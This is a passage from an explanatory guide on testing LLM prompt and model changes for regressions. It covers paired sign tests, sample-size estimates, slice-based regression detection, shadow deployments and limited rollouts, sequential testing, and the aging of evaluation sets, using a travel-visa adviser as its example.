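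This shows that the procedure can run routinely, but is weak evidence that the procedure makes good decisions. Task success averaged 97.9%, but a version could have fallen to 81% and still been promoted. A safety limit of 95% would pass a version that failed one safety test in twenty. Two people judged 60 of the answers, and their agreement with the system was close to chance (kappas of 0.17 and 0.00). Part of the reason is that the system also rejected answers for being slow, which the raters couldn't see. But a model grader also found content faults in nine of 40 answers the system had passed.

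### Comparing the versions case by case

A fixed limit can miss a large decline, so the developer also needs to compare the new version with the old one. Suppose she runs 200 different requests once on each version. The old prompt handles 170 correctly and the new one 162. The new prompt fails on 12 requests that the old one handled correctly and succeeds on four that the old one got wrong. The other 184 have the same result with both.

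If the two prompts were equally good, a changed case would be as likely to be a repair as a break. Getting 12 breaks and four repairs would then be like tossing a coin 16 times and getting a 12–4 split. The *exact sign test* (also known as the exact form of McNemar's test) adds up the chances of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

*p* = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.077.

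Two equally good prompts would produce a split this uneven about one time in thirteen. By the usual standard of 0.05, that isn't enough to conclude that the new prompt is worse, but it doesn't justify releasing it either. The best estimate is a loss of four percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from almost no loss to a loss of about eight. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results like this.

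Random variation between runs breaks and repairs cases equally often when the versions are equally good, so it doesn't bias the test. It does make real differences harder to see. Suppose a share *ψ* of cases changes result and the true loss is *d*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 0.05 level, the developer needs roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *ψ* / *d*²

cases. With 8% of cases changing, as here, a true loss of four points needs about 400 cases, two points about 1,600 and one point about 6,300. A three-point loss, about the size of the one that Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code, would need about 700.

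Published comparisons show the same dependence on the size of the test set. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) reports a difference of 4.5 points between two ways of combining models on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Sixteen results changed one way and seven the other, giving a *p*-value of 0.095. In *FutureBench* (2026), changing the prompt altered how often DeepSeek-V3 adopted a false answer by only 1.9 points, but with 902 questions and changes split 22 to five, the *p*-value was 0.002. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared prompts for classifying documents and could detect differences as small as about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents, but only 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001.

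The choice of cases matters as much as their number. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) accepts a new prompt if it fixes at least half of a group of similar failures and the test gives a *p*-value of at most 0.0625, which five repairs and no breaks would achieve. Every case in the group had already failed, so a developer who used this rule alone would miss any working case that the new prompt broke.

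Reading the changed cases is often the most useful step. The developer has 16 pairs of answers to read instead of 200. Suppose that in seven of the 12 broken cases the adviser asks for the traveller's passport even though the customer has already mentioned it. These seven cases share one fault with an obvious fix, so she adds "unless the customer has already told you" to the line.

She then needs new cases, because she wrote the fix with these in mind. She also decides beforehand how much loss she would accept, say three points overall. On 200 new requests, the revised prompt breaks five cases and repairs nine. The sign test gives a *p*-value of 0.42, so she can't say the prompt is better. But the confidence interval runs from a loss of about two points to a gain of about six, which rules out a three-point loss. If none of the five broken cases is severe, she has a reasonable argument for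 trying the prompt on customers.

### Testing groups of similar cases

An acceptable overall result can hide a decline on one kind of request, such as trips with a second entry into China. Ma and colleagues advise testing groups of similar cases, but this leaves the problems of how to form the groups and how to avoid running every case after every change. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates both tasks for agents that fix software faults, and calls the groups *slices*.

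1. The original agent attempts every case. The program records whether it succeeded and calculates ten measures of how it worked, such as the share of its steps spent on testing.
2. A search algorithm divides the cases into slices. It favours slices whose cases mostly all succeeded or all failed and in which the agent worked in a similar way.
3. After a change to the prompt or model, the new agent attempts between one and four cases from each slice.
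4. A classifier trained on earlier changes predicts if each slice has got worse, improved or stayed the same. It uses the change in the sampled cases' failure rate and the share of the slice that was sampled.
5. The program ranks the slices, with predicted regressions first. Within each category, it puts the slices where the agent's way of working has changed most at the top.

For the travel adviser, the second step might group double-entry trips into one slice because the adviser fails on them in the same way. After an edit, the developer would run two or three of these trips and look at the rest only if the slice ranked high.

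Muse and colleagues tested this on 500 programming tasks with two model changes and two prompt changes. A slice "regressed" if its failure rate rose at all.

| Change | Tasks solved, before and after | Regressed slices | Regressed slices the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 34% |
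| First prompt change | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 12% |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 25% |

The first prompt change mainly revised the instructions for handing in finished work, which seems unlikely to lower the success rate. The second raised the success rate by almost 25 points but made a fifth of the slices worse.

With one case per slice, the new agent attempts 52 or 60 of the 500 tasks, and with four it attempts 208 or 240. That would save about half to nine tenths of the runs, before any further runs on the slices that rank high. The researchers don't report savings in money or time. They measured how early the regressed slices appeared in the ranking, and CASPER beat a random order by 8% to 49%. The advantage was 8% to 34% with one case per slice and 37% to 46% with four.

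These gains are probably somewhat overstated. For each change, the researchers reported the best of 12 variants of the method, and they evaluated the rankings on samples in which half the slices had regressed. They also seem to have run each version only once per task, so some of the "regressed" slices may have got worse by chance. Random order is also a weak baseline, since a developer could rank slices by the severity of their failures without machine learning.

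CASPER also needs detailed logs and measures designed for the application. With 200 travel requests that cost a few cents each, running them all is simpler and misses less. CASPER makes more sense for agents whose runs take an hour, as long as the team still runs the full set before important releases.

### Exposing a small share of customers

A stored set never contains everything that customers will send, so the developer next runs a cautious trial on live traffic. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In a shadow deployment, the new version receives real requests but customers see only the old version's answers. In a limited rollout, a small group of customers gets the new answers, and the team agrees in advance on the conditions for stopping.

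A shadow deployment puts no customer at risk, but it roughly doubles the cost of each request. As in logged conversations, the customer is replying to the old adviser. This is a real drawback here because the new line is meant to make the adviser ask a question and use the reply. If an application can make bookings or send messages, the harness has to stop the shadow version from doing so.

For the limited rollout, the developer might send a random 5% of customers to the new version. Each customer should stay on one version, or the adviser might ask for a passport under one prompt and ignore the answer under the other. She should compare these customers with those on the old version over the same days, because a school holiday could change the mix of requests.

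She can't rely on complaints to find out whether something is wrong. Suppose the adviser has 2,000 conversations a day, so 100 go to the new version, and 8% of its answers are bad instead of 5%. If she or a validated grader judges every answer, she needs about 480 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which takes five days. If she only counts complaints, and one in twenty customers who get a bad answer complains, she needs about 10,000 conversations, or more than three months. Early reports about Claude Code were likewise hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, according to Anthropic. InfoQ reports that the company has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before reaching more people.

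The developer should be able to roll back with one switch that restores the old prompt, model version, settings and harness together. She should test that switch before the rollout and check that the provider isn't about to retire the old model. Her rule might be to stop the rollout after one confirmed false visa answer, or if the rate of bad answers rises by three percentage points. If a severe failure also occurs with the old version, rolling back won't solve it, and she may have to turn off visa advice until she fixes it.

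Monitoring continues after everyone has the new version, because the provider's model and the customers' requests can still change. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the prompt tests at least daily and flagging a decline of more than 5% over seven days. That threshold needs a large test set, because random failures can cause a drop that big in a small one. Adviser B's failures are all random, and on 50 cases its score would fall by more than five points between two runs about one time in five, even if nothing had changed.

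Neither proposal comes with much evidence. Zhou illustrates his framework with an assistant in a clinical research platform, but says that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations. He also sets no thresholds. Badagi and colleagues report no trial of their proposal. Most of the steps are established practice in ordinary software, which is a good reason to adopt them, but there are no figures on how many bad releases the full procedure prevents.

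### What the tests cost

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in one scenario takes about 100 runs. With 50 scenarios and complex agents that cost $5 to $15 per run, one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. At that price the same check would cost about $150, so the expense depends mostly on how much work the agent does per request.

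A *sequential test* saves runs by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the adviser used to succeed on 90% of runs and the developer wants to know if that has fallen to 80%. She starts with a ratio of 1. A success is slightly less likely at the lower rate, so each one multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9. A failure is twice as likely, so each one multiplies it by 2. She reports a regression if the ratio reaches 18 and passes the version if it falls to about 0.105. These limits keep false alarms to about 5% and missed regressions to about 10%. Five failures in a row from the start, or 20 successes in a row, would end the test. She sets the limits in advance, so she isn't just rerunning until the result looks good. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in three scenarios.

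The size of the test can also depend on the change. Zhou suggests a full set of tests for a new model provider and a smaller one for a minor prompt edit. But small edits can have large effects, so an edit should count as minor only if it could do little harm, however few words it changes. Running the code-based checks first also saves money, because a version that fails them never reaches the model grader.

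### Evaluation sets that wear out

An evaluation set becomes less useful over time even if nobody changes it. Entry rules change and make reference answers wrong, and customers start asking about places the set doesn't cover. Some tests also become too easy. One of Maiorano's five measures, whether the assistant kept track of earlier messages, was 100% in all 38 runs, so it never helped distinguish between versions.

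Adding new cases keeps the set relevant but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Maiorano's set grew from 59 to 133 questions while task success declined slightly. He plausibly attributes the decline to harder questions but acknowledges that only a fixed set could confirm this. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed core of cases, scoring new cases separately, and running both the old and new versions on all of them.

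The set also becomes less reliable as it is reused to choose between prompts. If the developer of adviser B tries ten equally good prompts on 200 cases, the highest score will typically be about 93%, even though each prompt's true success rate is 90%. She should therefore hold back some cases and use them only for release decisions.

### When reading is the better use of time

All this work is hard to justify for a prototype with five users who know that it makes mistakes. If a check takes ten hours to build and validate and saves half an hour of reading per change, it saves time overall only after 20 changes. Until then, the developer may do better to read 30 varied answers after each edit, especially while she is still changing her mind about what a good plan looks like. The work is also hard to justify for an internal tool whose users check every answer, as long as they have the knowledge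 and time to do so.

Severe failures are an exception, since even a prototype can give somebody false visa advice. A developer can set up a handful of stored requests with known answers in an afternoon, then rerun them after every edit and read the results herself.
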